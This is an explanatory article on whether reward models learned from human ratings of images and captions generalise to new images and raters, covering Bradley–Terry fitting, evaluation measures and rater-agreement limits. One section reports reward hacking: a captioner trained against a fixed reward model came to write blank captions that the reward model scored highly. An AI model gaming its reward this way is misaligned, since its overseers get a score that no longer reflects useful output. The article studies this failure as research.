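# Does a reward learned from human judgments carry over to new images and new raters, and how can one test it?

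## What is a learned reward, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

A learned reward is a score for how good an output is, learned from human judgments. Developers use such scores for systems that caption photographs or generate images from written descriptions, because no formula can determine in advance whether people will like the result. They can use the reward to rank outputs, filter out bad ones, or train the system to score higher. But people can judge only a small fraction of what these systems produce, and only some people do the judging. A learned reward is therefore useful to the extent that it still matches human judgment when the images or the raters are new.

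The generator is the system that produces the images or captions. A rater is a person who judges them, and a panel is the set of raters whose judgments serve one purpose, such as supplying training data or testing the result.

*Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a simple case. Volunteers saw a photograph with a machine-written caption and were asked whether the caption was good. They could answer yes or no, or skip the question. Ten people judged each caption. The researchers dropped captions with more than two skips, counted a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and rounded the average to the nearest eighth. For one photograph, "vehicles drive through a flooded street" scored 0.875, "automobile model in the rain" scored 0.5 and "a police car in the middle of the road" scored 0.125.

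That average is already a reward, and a training procedure can use it directly for any caption that people have rated. Scoring other captions requires a reward model, which is a trained function that takes an image and a caption and predicts the score people would have given. Levinboim and colleagues collected about 600,000 answers on roughly 55,000 image-caption pairs to fit one.

### Two ways to fit a reward model

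The simplest method is regression on the average ratings. The reward model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between that number and the raters' average. If the model gives the flooded-street caption 0.7, the error is (0.875 − 0.7)², or about 0.03. The resulting reward has an absolute scale, so 0.5 means that half the raters would say yes.

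An absolute scale is easy to keep consistent when raters only answer yes or no, but it takes more work when they give numerical scores. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) had raters score generated images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on four qualities. So that a 4 would mean the same thing to every rater, they provided 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each quality, and had raters go back and compare images that had received the same score.

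The other common method needs no shared scale. A rater sees two outputs and only says which is better, and the reward model fits those choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. Suppose the reward model gives image A 1.2 and image B 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.45, or 0.69. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty over the whole set of votes. Raters can also rank several images at once, which gives many pairs with little extra effort. In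 *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had raters rank four to nine images for each prompt (the text given to the image generator) and obtained 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. If raters only compare images made for the same prompt, a different constant could be added to the rewards for each prompt and the model would fit the votes equally well. Raw rewards should therefore be compared across prompts with caution.

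The formula also assumes that how often raters prefer A to B and B to C determines how often they prefer A to C. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The formula then requires them to prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time, but real raters may not.

Jin and colleagues object that this penalty can push scores too far apart. In the example above, widening the gap from 0.8 to 3 cuts the penalty for a correct prediction from 0.37 to 0.05. When all the votes on a pair agree, as they must when there is only one, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, so the reward model can end up with a huge gap between two images that a rater would have called nearly equal. Their own training penalises a wrong gap as well as a wrong score. But someone who only wants to pick the best of several outputs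 needs only the right order, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

Either method can score an image that no rater has seen, because training fits a function from the features of an output to a reward, much as a sports analyst might estimate a new team's strength from its line-up and budget. When Bradley–Terry ranks chatbots against each other, as Sun and colleagues describe, 130 systems share more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each system gets its own score. In reward modelling, a typical output appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. Predictions for a new image can go wrong because it may have features that the votes never covered.

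### Three measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output the human preferred. If it does so for 13 pairs out of 20, its accuracy is 65%; guessing gives 50%. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half correct and, as is usual, measure accuracy on preferences that were absent from training.

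Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by human judgment and then by CLIP score, an older automatic measure of how well an image fits its text. CLIP score placed the humans' top four generators second, fourth, third and first, and placed the last two in the same order as the humans did. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/(6 × 35) = 0.6. Their own reward model, ImageReward, produced exactly the human order, a correlation of 1.

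Win rate measures a generator, whereas the other two measure a reward model. The generator and a baseline each produce an output for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one; the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the generator wins. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that accounts for both what people prefer and how often the generator produces it. Accuracy on a fixed list of pairs doesn't account for how often the generator produces such outputs, which may be rarely. They add that, in earlier experiments on language models, this accuracy correlated little with win rate.

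A win rate also depends on the judge. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on a learned preference reward alone and compared it with its untrained version. The trained version's win rate was 50.7% with one AI judge and 41.7% with another, so whether training seemed to help at all depended on the judge.

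### Three claims that often run together

The claim that a reward generalises may mean that the reward model predicts how people judge new images, that it predicts the judgments of new raters, or that a generator trained on the reward produces outputs that new raters prefer. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

A reward model fitted to the votes of a panel that likes saturated colour could predict that panel's votes on thousands of new images and still do badly with raters who prefer muted colour. Conversely, a reward model might memorise scores on which almost everyone agrees, and so match any panel on the training images, but fail to give useful scores for new images.

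The claim about the trained generator is even harder to support, because training changes which outputs the reward model has to score. Searching for high rewards finds outputs that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Seo, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, fitted a rating estimator with a Spearman correlation of about 0.52 on held-out captions, but the generator they trained on it did not improve according to human raters. Ban and colleagues fitted a far larger reward model to about five million human votes on images from more than 100 generators. When they trained on that reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

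Prediction accuracy can still be useful. Jin and colleagues report 88.6% agreement with human preferences for the smaller of their two reward models. They also report a net human preference of 41.3% for images from a generator trained on their reward over images from a baseline without that step. High prediction accuracy and a preferred generator went together here, but it took a separate experiment to show this.

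### Old and new images, old and new raters

Leaving trained generators aside, we can test a reward model on images from the training data or new ones, and with raters from the training panel or new raters.

| | Raters who supplied training judgments | Raters who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the training data | Checks the fit to the training data | Checks whether a fresh panel agrees about familiar images |
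| New images | The ordinary test set | Checks images and raters together |

An ordinary test set covers the lower left cell. Researchers collect all the judgments from one pool of raters, set some images or prompts aside and test on those. Levinboim and colleagues divided their data so that no image appeared in both the training and test sets (an image-disjoint split), and their best model reached a Spearman correlation of 0.53 on the test images. But with a split by image, the same rater can still contribute to both sets. A rater-disjoint split prevents this.

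Changing the raters can matter even when everything else stays put. In the same data, two different generators happened to write "people walking along the beach" for the same photograph, and each copy went to its own set of ten raters. One copy scored 0.25 and the other 0.5. (Disagreement of this kind also limits how well any reward model can do.)

Newness is a matter of degree, although the table makes it look like a yes-or-no matter. The mildest test uses new images for prompts that were in the training data, since the reward model has already been trained on human judgments of other images for those prompts. A prompt-disjoint split, in which no prompt appears in both the training and test data, is a harder test. Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 466 prompts kept out of training, and it agreed with the raters on 65.14% of the image pairs.

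A new generator is a bigger change, because it has its own style and makes its own mistakes. A reward model has to handle this change whenever a better generator comes out. A generator being trained against the reward is also new in this sense, and it keeps changing as it trains.

A new dataset changes the subjects and the kind of image or prompt all at once. How much a reward model's accuracy drops depends heavily on the dataset. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that widely used reward models agreed with raters on about 62 to 67% of the pairs in ImageReward's test set. They then held the image fixed and offered two prompts, only one of which described it correctly. On one set of these questions, about the relative positions of objects, ImageReward scored 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. These questions have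 right answers, so they do not measure taste, but a rater who wanted the cup on the left of the plate would care whether the image showed it there.

New raters also differ in how close they are to the original ones. The closest are other members of the same pool: more volunteers from the same platform, recruited in the same way and answering the same question. For example, Ban and colleagues trained a generator on a mixture of human preference and automated checks. Users of Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of competing AI systems, rated it 69 points above its untrained version, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of direct contests. But the preference reward was also based on Arena votes, so the result shows only that new votes from the same pool favoured the trained generator. Some of the voters may well have been the same people.

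Raters recruited in a different way provide a harder test. Levinboim and colleagues took the reward model they had fitted to volunteers' answers and tried it on captions that trained professionals had judged for correctness and helpfulness, on photographs from outside the original collection. To filter out bad captions, they set the threshold so that 80% of the captions shown to users would be both correct and helpful by the professionals' standard. At that level, the reward model accepted 71% of the good captions, while a comparison model that matched images to text without any human ratings accepted 21%. So the volunteers' yes-or-no answers carried over to stricter judges and unfamiliar pictures. But the test changed the images, the raters and the question together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the remaining errors.

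Selection can also work in the other direction. Xu and colleagues drew their 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more closely than others did. This is a sensible way to get clean answers, but we learn little from it about the average new rater.

The furthest grade is a different population, with a different culture, profession or taste. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reason to expect problems here. Sun and colleagues set out the standard reading, in which every output has one fixed underlying value, each rater sees that value with a personal bias, and the probability in the formula comes from drawing a rater at random. The 0.69 in the earlier example would then mean that 69 out of 100 raters prefer A. The same formula also follows if the randomness lies in the individual comparison, in which case every rater usually picks A but sometimes picks B. We cannot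 tell these situations apart from a single vote per pair, but the difference matters for a new rater, who on the standard reading may be one of the 31 who firmly prefer B. The underlying value is also specific to the population that supplied the votes. Another population may have a different one, which more votes from the original panel would not reveal.

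## What did the captioning study find on new images with new raters?

In 2019 Seo and colleagues trained an image captioner on ratings from one panel, then had different people judge its captions for photographs it had not seen. The study was an early direct test of whether human judgments carry over to new images and new raters. They tried two main ways of training on the ratings. Using a reward model didn't help, but the new raters liked the captions better when the captioner was trained on the ratings directly.

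### Where the ratings came from

The ratings were a by-product of developing captioning models. Researchers regularly ask people whether a new version's captions are good, but usually keep only the overall average. Levinboim and colleagues kept the score for every caption and published the collection as the Caption-Quality dataset.

The researchers drew 16,000 photographs at random from Open Images, a large public collection, and removed those that showed faces, for legal and privacy reasons. Several captioning models then generated captions for the rest. The models were variants of one design, all trained on Conceptual Captions, which contains about 3.3 million web images with captions taken from the descriptive text in web pages. They differed in how they processed the image, how many detected objects they used and how they searched for the best wording, so most photographs received several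 different captions.

Unpaid volunteers on Google's crowdsourcing site then judged each caption as good or bad. Levinboim and colleagues deliberately didn't define "good". People who interpret the word differently will disagree about a mediocre caption, so the researchers measured quality by the share of volunteers who called a caption good. A caption that nine out of ten volunteers call good is probably better than one that only five do. The scores were fairly stable when a second group happened to rate the same caption.

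In the image-disjoint split, the training set has 11,027 photographs with 58,354 rated captions, the tuning set has 654 photographs with 2,392 captions, and the test set has 1,237 photographs with 4,592 captions. The same volunteer could have voted on captions in all three sets.

Seo and colleagues report much larger counts for what they describe as the same dataset: about 130,000, 7,000 and 7,000 captions. They trained one of their captioners on roughly 72,000 well-rated captions from the training set, more than the entire training set that Levinboim and colleagues list. Seo and colleagues probably used a larger edition of the data.

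### How to train on a rating

A captioner writes a caption word by word, assigning a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a caption c gives p(c|I), the probability that it writes the whole caption for image I. Ordinary training raises the probability of the captions that came with the images, treating them all as equally good. It gives no negative feedback on bad captions that the captioner tends to write.

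Ratings contain both kinds of information. Seo and colleagues therefore set out to maximise the expected rating of the captioner's output:

J = Σ P(I) Σ p(c|I) × r(c|I)

The outer sum runs over images and the inner one over captions. P(I) is how often image I occurs in the data and r(c|I) is the human rating. To increase J they used policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the captioner and an action is a caption.) The technique samples captions from the captioner and adjusts its parameters by the average of

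(r(c|I) − b) × ∇ ln p(c|I)

Changing the parameters in the direction ∇ ln p(c|I) makes caption c more likely. The number b is a typical rating. If b is 0.6, this term is multiplied by 0.275 for a caption rated 0.875, which makes the caption more likely, and by −0.475 for a caption rated 0.125, which makes it less likely. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all captions add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

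People have rated only four or five captions per photograph, and the captioner can write an enormous number of others, so a newly sampled caption will rarely have a rating.

**OnPG**, short for on-policy policy gradient, fills the gap with a reward model. Seo and colleagues first fitted the reward model to the Caption-Quality ratings by regression. During training, the captioner writes a caption for an image, the reward model predicts its rating, and that prediction r̃(c|I) takes the place of the human rating:

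(r̃(c|I) − b) × ∇ ln p(c|I)

Here b is a running average of the predicted ratings. "On-policy" means that the captions come from the captioner in its current state. The method can learn from any of these captions if the reward model scores it sensibly.

**OffPG**, the off-policy version, takes its captions from the ratings dataset, so that a real human rating is nearly always available. For each image, it draws one caption from the distribution

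q(c|I) = (1 − ε) × p_D(c|I) + ε × U(c)

p_D is the distribution of the rated captions for that image, U gives every possible caption the same tiny probability, and ε is a small positive number. Almost every draw is therefore a rated caption. When U does produce an unrated one, the method sets its reward to b, so that r − b is zero and the caption has no effect.

Drawing from the dataset creates a distortion, because it gives a caption the captioner would hardly ever write as much influence as one it writes all the time. Importance weights correct for this. They multiply each push by the ratio of the two probabilities:

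[p(c|I) / q(c|I)] × (r(c|I) − b) × ∇ ln p(c|I)

A rated caption is drawn with probability q and weighted by p/q, where p is the probability the captioner assigns to it. Its average influence is therefore p, the same as if the captioner had been writing the captions. Suppose a photograph has four rated captions, each with a q of about 0.25, and volunteers gave two of them 0.125. The captioner assigns a probability of 0.1 to one of these bad captions and 0.01 to the other. (Real probabilities of whole captions are usually far smaller.) Their weights are 0.4 and 0.04, so when b, set at 0.6, is subtracted from each rating, the pushes are −0.19 and −0.019. Among bad captions, training mostly pushes down the ones the captioner is likely to write.

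The weights don't recover the true expected rating, though. Setting the reward of unrated captions to b means assuming they are all exactly average. This is crude, but it has the big advantage that the captioner can't get a high reward for writing something strange that no human has looked at.

With both methods, the researchers started from a captioner already trained on Conceptual Captions and continued the ordinary training alongside the new one, to avoid overfitting to the ratings:

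total gradient = α × (gradient from ratings) + (gradient from ordinary training)

The number α sets how much the ratings count.

### The test

Seo and colleagues compared five captioners. Baseline, which learned from Conceptual Captions alone, was a strong comparison because its design had the best single-model result in Google's 2019 captioning competition, the Conceptual Captions Challenge. Baseline+ (0.5) and Baseline+ (0.7) used the ratings simply as a filter. The researchers took the machine-written captions rated above 0.5 or 0.7, about 72,000 or 51,000 of them, and added them to the training data as if they were ordinary captions. These two models therefore learned nothing from the captions rated below the cutoff. The other two captioners were OnPG and OffPG.

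All five captioned the 1,000 photographs of T2, the test set on which Google had human evaluators judge the competition's leading entries. T2 also comes from Open Images, so its photographs are similar in kind to the rated ones, but the two sets don't overlap.

Six people judged each caption as good or bad, answering the same question as the volunteers. Seo and colleagues say that these raters were different people from those who supplied the training ratings, but they don't say how they recruited them, so it is hard to tell how different the new raters' standards could have been.

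In a separate test, three professional raters saw each photograph with two captions side by side, one from Baseline and one from another captioner, in random order and without labels. They said which caption would be more useful to someone who couldn't see the image (informativeness), which had fewer mistakes (correctness) and which was better written (fluency). A caption scored 1 if the rater found it much better than Baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 if the two seemed equal. Scores were negative when Baseline's was better.

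### The results

The table shows the percentage of captions judged good, and the side-by-side scores multiplied by 100. A side-by-side score of 100 would mean that every rater always found the new caption much better than Baseline's.

| | Baseline | Baseline+ (0.5) | Baseline+ (0.7) | OnPG | OffPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, all votes | 66.23 ± 0.60 | 66.68 ± 0.61 | 65.83 ± 0.62 | 65.97 ± 0.61 | 68.42 ± 0.61 |
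| Good, by majority | 66.30 ± 1.49 | 66.50 ± 1.48 | 65.20 ± 1.51 | 66.40 ± 1.48 | 69.70 ± 1.46 |
| Informativeness | | 1.78 ± 0.85 | 0.70 ± 0.58 | −0.33 ± 0.90 | 7.45 ± 1.06 |
| Correctness | | 0.18 ± 0.49 | 0.68 ± 0.33 | −0.35 ± 0.62 | 5.90 ± 0.80 |
| Fluency | | 0.10 ± 0.28 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.08 ± 0.20 | 1.69 ± 0.31 |

OffPG is the only captioner that clearly moved. By majority vote, 697 of its 1,000 captions were good, against 663 for Baseline.

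In the original table, Seo and colleagues list OffPG's gain over all votes as 3.19 points, but 68.42 minus 66.23 is 2.19. Every other gain they list is the difference between two scores, so either the gain or the score of 68.42 is a misprint (a score of 69.42 would produce 3.19). The mismatch appears in a copy with the 2020 copyright line of AAAI, the AI conference that published the study. The cautious choice is 2.19.

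Seo and colleagues describe the ± values as confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling, which recomputes a score many times on random redraws of the data. But the values match the size of a single standard error, which is 0.61 points for 6,000 independent votes of which 66% are yes. The usual 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side. If the ± values are standard errors, the gain of 2.19 points has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 3.9, and the majority-vote gain of 3.40 points has one from about −0.7 to 7.5, which includes zero.

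These calculations are rough, and the intervals could be too narrow or too wide. The six votes on each caption tend to agree, so 6,000 votes contain less information than 6,000 independent ones, and the true interval for the first gain is probably wider. But both captioners described the same photographs, so comparing them photograph by photograph would probably narrow both intervals. The yes-or-no test alone makes an improvement likely but not certain.

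The side-by-side test is much stronger evidence. OffPG's gain in informativeness is seven times its ± value, and its small gain in fluency is more than five times its own. Chance is a poor explanation for gains this far above their ± values, even if those values are also single standard errors. The gains are modest, however. Raters would produce a score of 7.5 if, in 100 comparisons, they found OffPG's caption slightly better 30 times, slightly worse 15 times and equal 55 times.

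The well-rated captions did little for the two Baseline+ systems, which produced the same caption as Baseline, word for word, more than half the time. Seo and colleagues point out that the added captions came from earlier captioners trained on the same data, so Baseline already gave them a high probability. The low ratings, by contrast, mark captions that are likely but bad. Fewer than 16% of OffPG's captions were identical to Baseline's, and many of the changes removed claims that Baseline had added arbitrarily, such as calling a race a "half marathon" or some flowers the "most beautiful" in the world.

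This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low ratings. Rated captions made up only about 2% of the training data for the Baseline+ systems, but half of every training batch for OffPG. OffPG therefore trained far more on rated captions and on photographs from Open Images, the collection from which the test images came. That extra training could explain some of its advantage. Training OffPG again with the ratings shuffled among the captions would have shown how much.

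### Why the reward model failed

The reward model behind OnPG combined features of the image with a representation of the caption from BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. By the ordinary test, it carried over to new images moderately well. Its Spearman correlation on the held-out Caption-Quality photographs was close to the 0.519 that Levinboim and colleagues first reported for their best model. Still, the captioner trained on this reward model did no better than Baseline on any measure.

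Seo and colleagues varied α, the weight on the ratings, and repeated the side-by-side test on 200 of the T2 photographs. With a very small α, ordinary training dominated and neither method changed much. As α grew, OffPG improved on all three qualities while OnPG got worse. At an α of 100, OnPG produced the same caption for every photograph. Such captions were empty or a single full stop, yet the reward model scored them above 0.9, which means it predicted that more than nine in ten people would call them good.

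The ratings contained no captions like these, so the reward model was never trained to score them low. The held-out captions came from the same sort of captioner as the training captions, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. The correlation of 0.52 measures how well the reward model ranks the captions that working captioners normally write. But policy gradient raises the probability of any caption that scores above average, so once the captioner happens to write a broken caption that scores 0.9, training makes it write more of them.

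So the reward model failed because the captions were unlike those it was trained on. It would presumably have overrated a blank caption on a training photograph too. Differences in taste between panels can't explain the collapse, since any panel would reject a blank caption.

The researchers added hand-written rules to catch some of these cases, but expected others to keep appearing during training. They compared the collapse to a known problem with generative adversarial networks, where a generator trains against a second network that judges its output. That second network keeps learning and so has some chance to correct itself, whereas OnPG's reward model stayed fixed. In earlier reinforcement-learning work, raters gave feedback during training. With such feedback, raters could have marked the blank captions as bad and the researchers could have refitted the reward model, but Seo and colleagues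 had only ratings collected beforehand. The collapse is an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the reward rises while human judgment of the output stalls or falls. Later studies with much larger reward models found milder forms.

OnPG also had practical handicaps, so its results don't show that training on a reward model can't work. The reward model increased the number of parameters by 65% and more than doubled the memory needed for gradients, so the researchers had to train OnPG with smaller batches. OnPG was over ten times slower than the other methods. The researchers say their conclusion about the two methods may not be definitive.

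The experiment with α also means that the main result may slightly overstate OffPG's performance. If the researchers used that experiment to choose α for the full test, they picked the winning version using a fifth of the test photographs.

### What carried over

In the abstract that AAAI published, Seo and colleagues state that their method learns to generalise the raters' judgments to unseen images, as judged by different people. This fairly describes OffPG's captions, but it is not evidence that a reward model generalises, because OffPG never fitted a model to predict how people would rate a caption. Training on the ratings changed the captioner's parameters, and the benefit carried over to its captions for new images. For example, making an unsupported "half marathon" less likely on one photograph of runners presumably makes it less likely on others.

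Training a better captioner may not require a reward model, since OffPG worked without one. But filtering out bad captions before users see them requires a score for each new caption, and OffPG's success doesn't show that such scores are reliable.

The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost because the raters were new. The yes-or-no test kept the question the same but changed the images and the raters together, and the side-by-side test changed the question and the format as well. Suppose the original volunteers had judged the same 1,000 photographs. If OffPG had gained 4.4 points with them, its 2.19-point gain with the new raters would mean that about half of the benefit depended on who was judging. If it had gained 2.19 points with the volunteers too, changing the raters would have made no difference to the gain. Seo and colleagues report no scores from the original volunteers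 on these captions, so either is possible. They also don't report how the new raters judged OffPG on the photographs it had trained on, which would have isolated the effect of new images.

Still, a positive result after several simultaneous changes is more informative than a negative one would have been. The benefit survived, so no single change can have eliminated the benefit unless another made up for it. Professionals answering specific questions also favoured a captioner trained on volunteers' quick answers to a vague question.

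Captions may be an easy case, however. A caption is often bad because it doesn't match the photograph, and people with different tastes can agree that it describes something that isn't there. They have less reason to agree on which of two accurate images looks better, so the success with captions is weaker evidence about rewards for image generators.

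## How much do raters agree, and what limit does that set?

When raters disagree, no reward model can match all of them. An accuracy of 65% on image pairs might mean that the model is poor, or that the raters were so divided that no model could do much better. To tell which, we need to know the agreement limit, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach given how much the raters disagree. This limit is often higher than the rate at which raters agree with one another.

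### The limit for pairs

Suppose a share p of the raters prefers image A to image B and the rest prefer B. Draw two of them at random. Both prefer A with probability p², and both prefer B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A reward model gives one answer for the pair. Its best choice is the more popular image, which matches a randomly drawn rater with probability

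max(p, 1 − p)

If 80% of raters prefer A, two randomly drawn raters agree 68% of the time, but a model that picks A agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. The model scores 12 points higher without having better judgment than people, because it always picks the majority's choice and a randomly drawn rater sometimes doesn't.

A real test set mixes easy pairs with hard ones, and then the average agreement no longer fixes the limit. If every pair splits 80 to 20, agreement is 68% and the limit is 80%. Now suppose that raters are unanimous on 36% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 64%. Two raters still agree 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the limit is now 68% too, because no model can do better than guess on an even split. In general, if two raters agree on a share a of the pairs, the limit lies somewhere between a and

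(1 + √(2a − 1))/2

Researchers can narrow this range by collecting several votes on each pair, but with only a few votes, the average majority share overestimates the limit. Three raters who must choose always produce a majority of at least two to one, so even if they all chose at random, the average majority share would be 75%, when the true limit is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a similar bias in limits estimated from a few emotion labels per item. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting how often two different raters agree, because raters choosing at random agree half the time on average, however few of them there are.

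The limit also depends on what counts as the right answer. At p = 0.8, the best model matches one rater 80% of the time, the majority of three raters about 90% of the time and the majority of nine about 98% of the time. The limit applies only to models that give the same answer for every rater, so a model given the rater's identity could do better.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) is about how to show that a model is better than people at tasks where a right answer exists but nobody can observe it. It proves that the average rater's accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between raters, assuming that one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right. (The average includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large panel.) With 68% agreement the bound is about 82%, so a model that is right more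 often than that must be better than the average rater, but a model that matches individual raters more than 68% of the time need not be.

### The limit for averaged ratings

Averaged ratings have a limit too, because a different panel would have produced a different average. Levinboim and colleagues measured this by having 509 captions rated twice, four weeks apart, by ten people each time. The crowdsourcing platform only roughly guaranteed that the second ten were different people. The mean difference between the two scores was 0.015, so the two panels were about equally strict. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.212, and 85% of captions had two scores within 0.25. Scores are multiples of 1/8, so the other 15% shifted by at least 0.375, enough to turn a mediocre caption into a very good one.

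Levinboim and colleagues conclude that the ratings are consistent and reproducible. That conclusion is fair for averages over many captions, but a single caption's score is quite noisy.

Chance alone produces about this much noise, so we don't need to suppose that the two panels had different standards. If 70% of all potential raters would call a caption good, the average of ten votes has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021. The difference between two independent panels' averages has twice that variance, 0.042, or a standard deviation of about 0.205. The standard deviation would be slightly higher for evenly divided captions (0.224) and lower for more popular ones, so the match with 0.212 is only approximate.

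The repeat also gives a floor for the error of any reward model. Think of each score as the true share of people who like the caption plus an error from the particular ten who voted. Subtracting one score from the other removes the true share and leaves two errors, so the variance of one error is half the variance of the difference:

0.212²/2 = 0.022

A model that predicted the true share for every caption would still have a mean squared error of 0.022 on these ratings. The best model that Levinboim and colleagues trained had an error of 0.053 on the test set, so about two fifths of its error was unavoidable if the 509 captions are typical of that set. The researchers found similar figures on another set of captions, which makes this assumption more plausible.

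The model looks even better when compared with a second human panel. Using one panel's scores to predict the other's would give a mean squared error of about 0.212², or 0.045, not far below the model's 0.053. But this comparison favours the model, because it can learn to lower its squared error by guessing closer to the average, which a panel of ten doesn't do.

The model looks worse when judged by correlation. For a well-calibrated model, the squared error equals the variance of the ratings times one minus the squared correlation. A squared error of 0.053 and a correlation of 0.53 therefore imply a variance of about 0.074. Noise accounts for 0.022 of that, so about 70% of the variance reflects real differences between captions. The highest correlation a model could reach is the square root of that share, roughly 0.84. This calculation is rough, partly because it treats a Spearman correlation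 as a Pearson correlation, but the gap between 0.53 and 0.84 is too large for rater disagreement to explain.

More raters per image raise this limit. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates the highest correlation a model could reach with people's ratings of how safe places look in images. The estimate is 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The study averaged 7.4 ratings per image, which gives a limit of 0.737. Its model reached 0.262, about a third of that limit, so disagreement among raters doesn't fully explain the low correlation.

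### ImageReward's raters

Xu and colleagues used an algorithm to select a varied set of 10,000 real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and generated images. They recruited raters with help from a data annotation company, and most had at least a college-level education. The raters trained on written guidelines that included advice on how to handle conflicts between qualities. They scored each image on its fit to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the images. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back for relabelling.

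Even after this training and checking, the raters often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement on 778 image pairs from 40 separate prompts, and they also judged these pairs themselves. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which two parties preferred the same image. The ± values presumably describe variation between people or prompts.

| | Researchers | Hired raters | Majority of hired raters |
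|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 71.2 ± 11.1 | 65.3 ± 8.5 | 73.4 ± 6.2 |
| Hired raters | 65.3 ± 8.5 | 65.3 ± 5.6 | 53.9 ± 5.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.5 ± 2.5 | 65.3 ± 3.7 | 70.5 ± 18.6 |
| CLIP score | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 54.3 ± 3.2 | 54.4 ± 21.1 |

The hired raters agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and ImageReward agreed with them exactly as often. Given that level of agreement between raters, the highest agreement any model could reach with them is somewhere between 65.3% and 77.7%. ImageReward may therefore have been at the limit already, or as much as 12 points below it.

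In the table, the hired raters matched their own majority only 53.9% of the time, which is odd because they matched each other 65.3% of the time. A rater should match the majority at least as often as they match another single rater. The 53.9% could come from a counting rule, such as counting tied votes as misses, or it could be a mistake. I would not use it as a human benchmark.

The limit for these 40 prompts also may not apply to ImageReward's main test, where the model scored 65.14% on 6,399 pairs. That test favoured raters who agree with the researchers, which makes the researchers' taste part of the standard and can raise a score without any change in the model. For example, if half the raters pick the more popular image 85% of the time and the other half pick it 65% of the time, a model that always picks the popular image scores 75% with the whole pool but 85% with only the more conventional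 half.

Text data show a similar pattern. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict individual raters' answers. The models made larger errors for raters who disagreed more with the others. A rater's agreement with the others predicted performance far better than the amount of data from that rater, which the researchers had expected to matter.

We can't tell how much the selection helped ImageReward. Its agreement with hired raters on the 40 prompts was almost the same as its test score, which suggests a small effect. But the two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty, and the raters for the 40 prompts may not have been typical.

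### Agreement depends on the images

Raters agree more often when one image is plainly worse. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had ten people rank each group of images in the test set of HPD v2, a large dataset of image preferences. They calculated agreement separately for each pair of image generators. The table shows some of their results, along with the range that the formula above gives for the limit.

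| Images compared | Agreement between raters | Range for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% | 61.6–74.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% | 62.1–74.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8% | 65.8–78.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAFITE | 88.3% | 88.3–93.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% | 93.1–96.4% |

Raters from the same pool, following the same instructions, agreed on about 62% to 93% of pairs. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed less when comparing images from generators of similar quality. A perfect model could score at most 74% when predicting single votes between FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, while a mediocre one might score 85% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE. Researchers could therefore raise a model's measured accuracy by adding an old, weak generator to the test set.

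Over the whole test set, two raters agreed 78.1% of the time, and a single rater matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The reward model HPS v2 scored 83.3%. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many people's choices can learn their average preference and so be more accurate than a single person, as the 80–20 example suggests.

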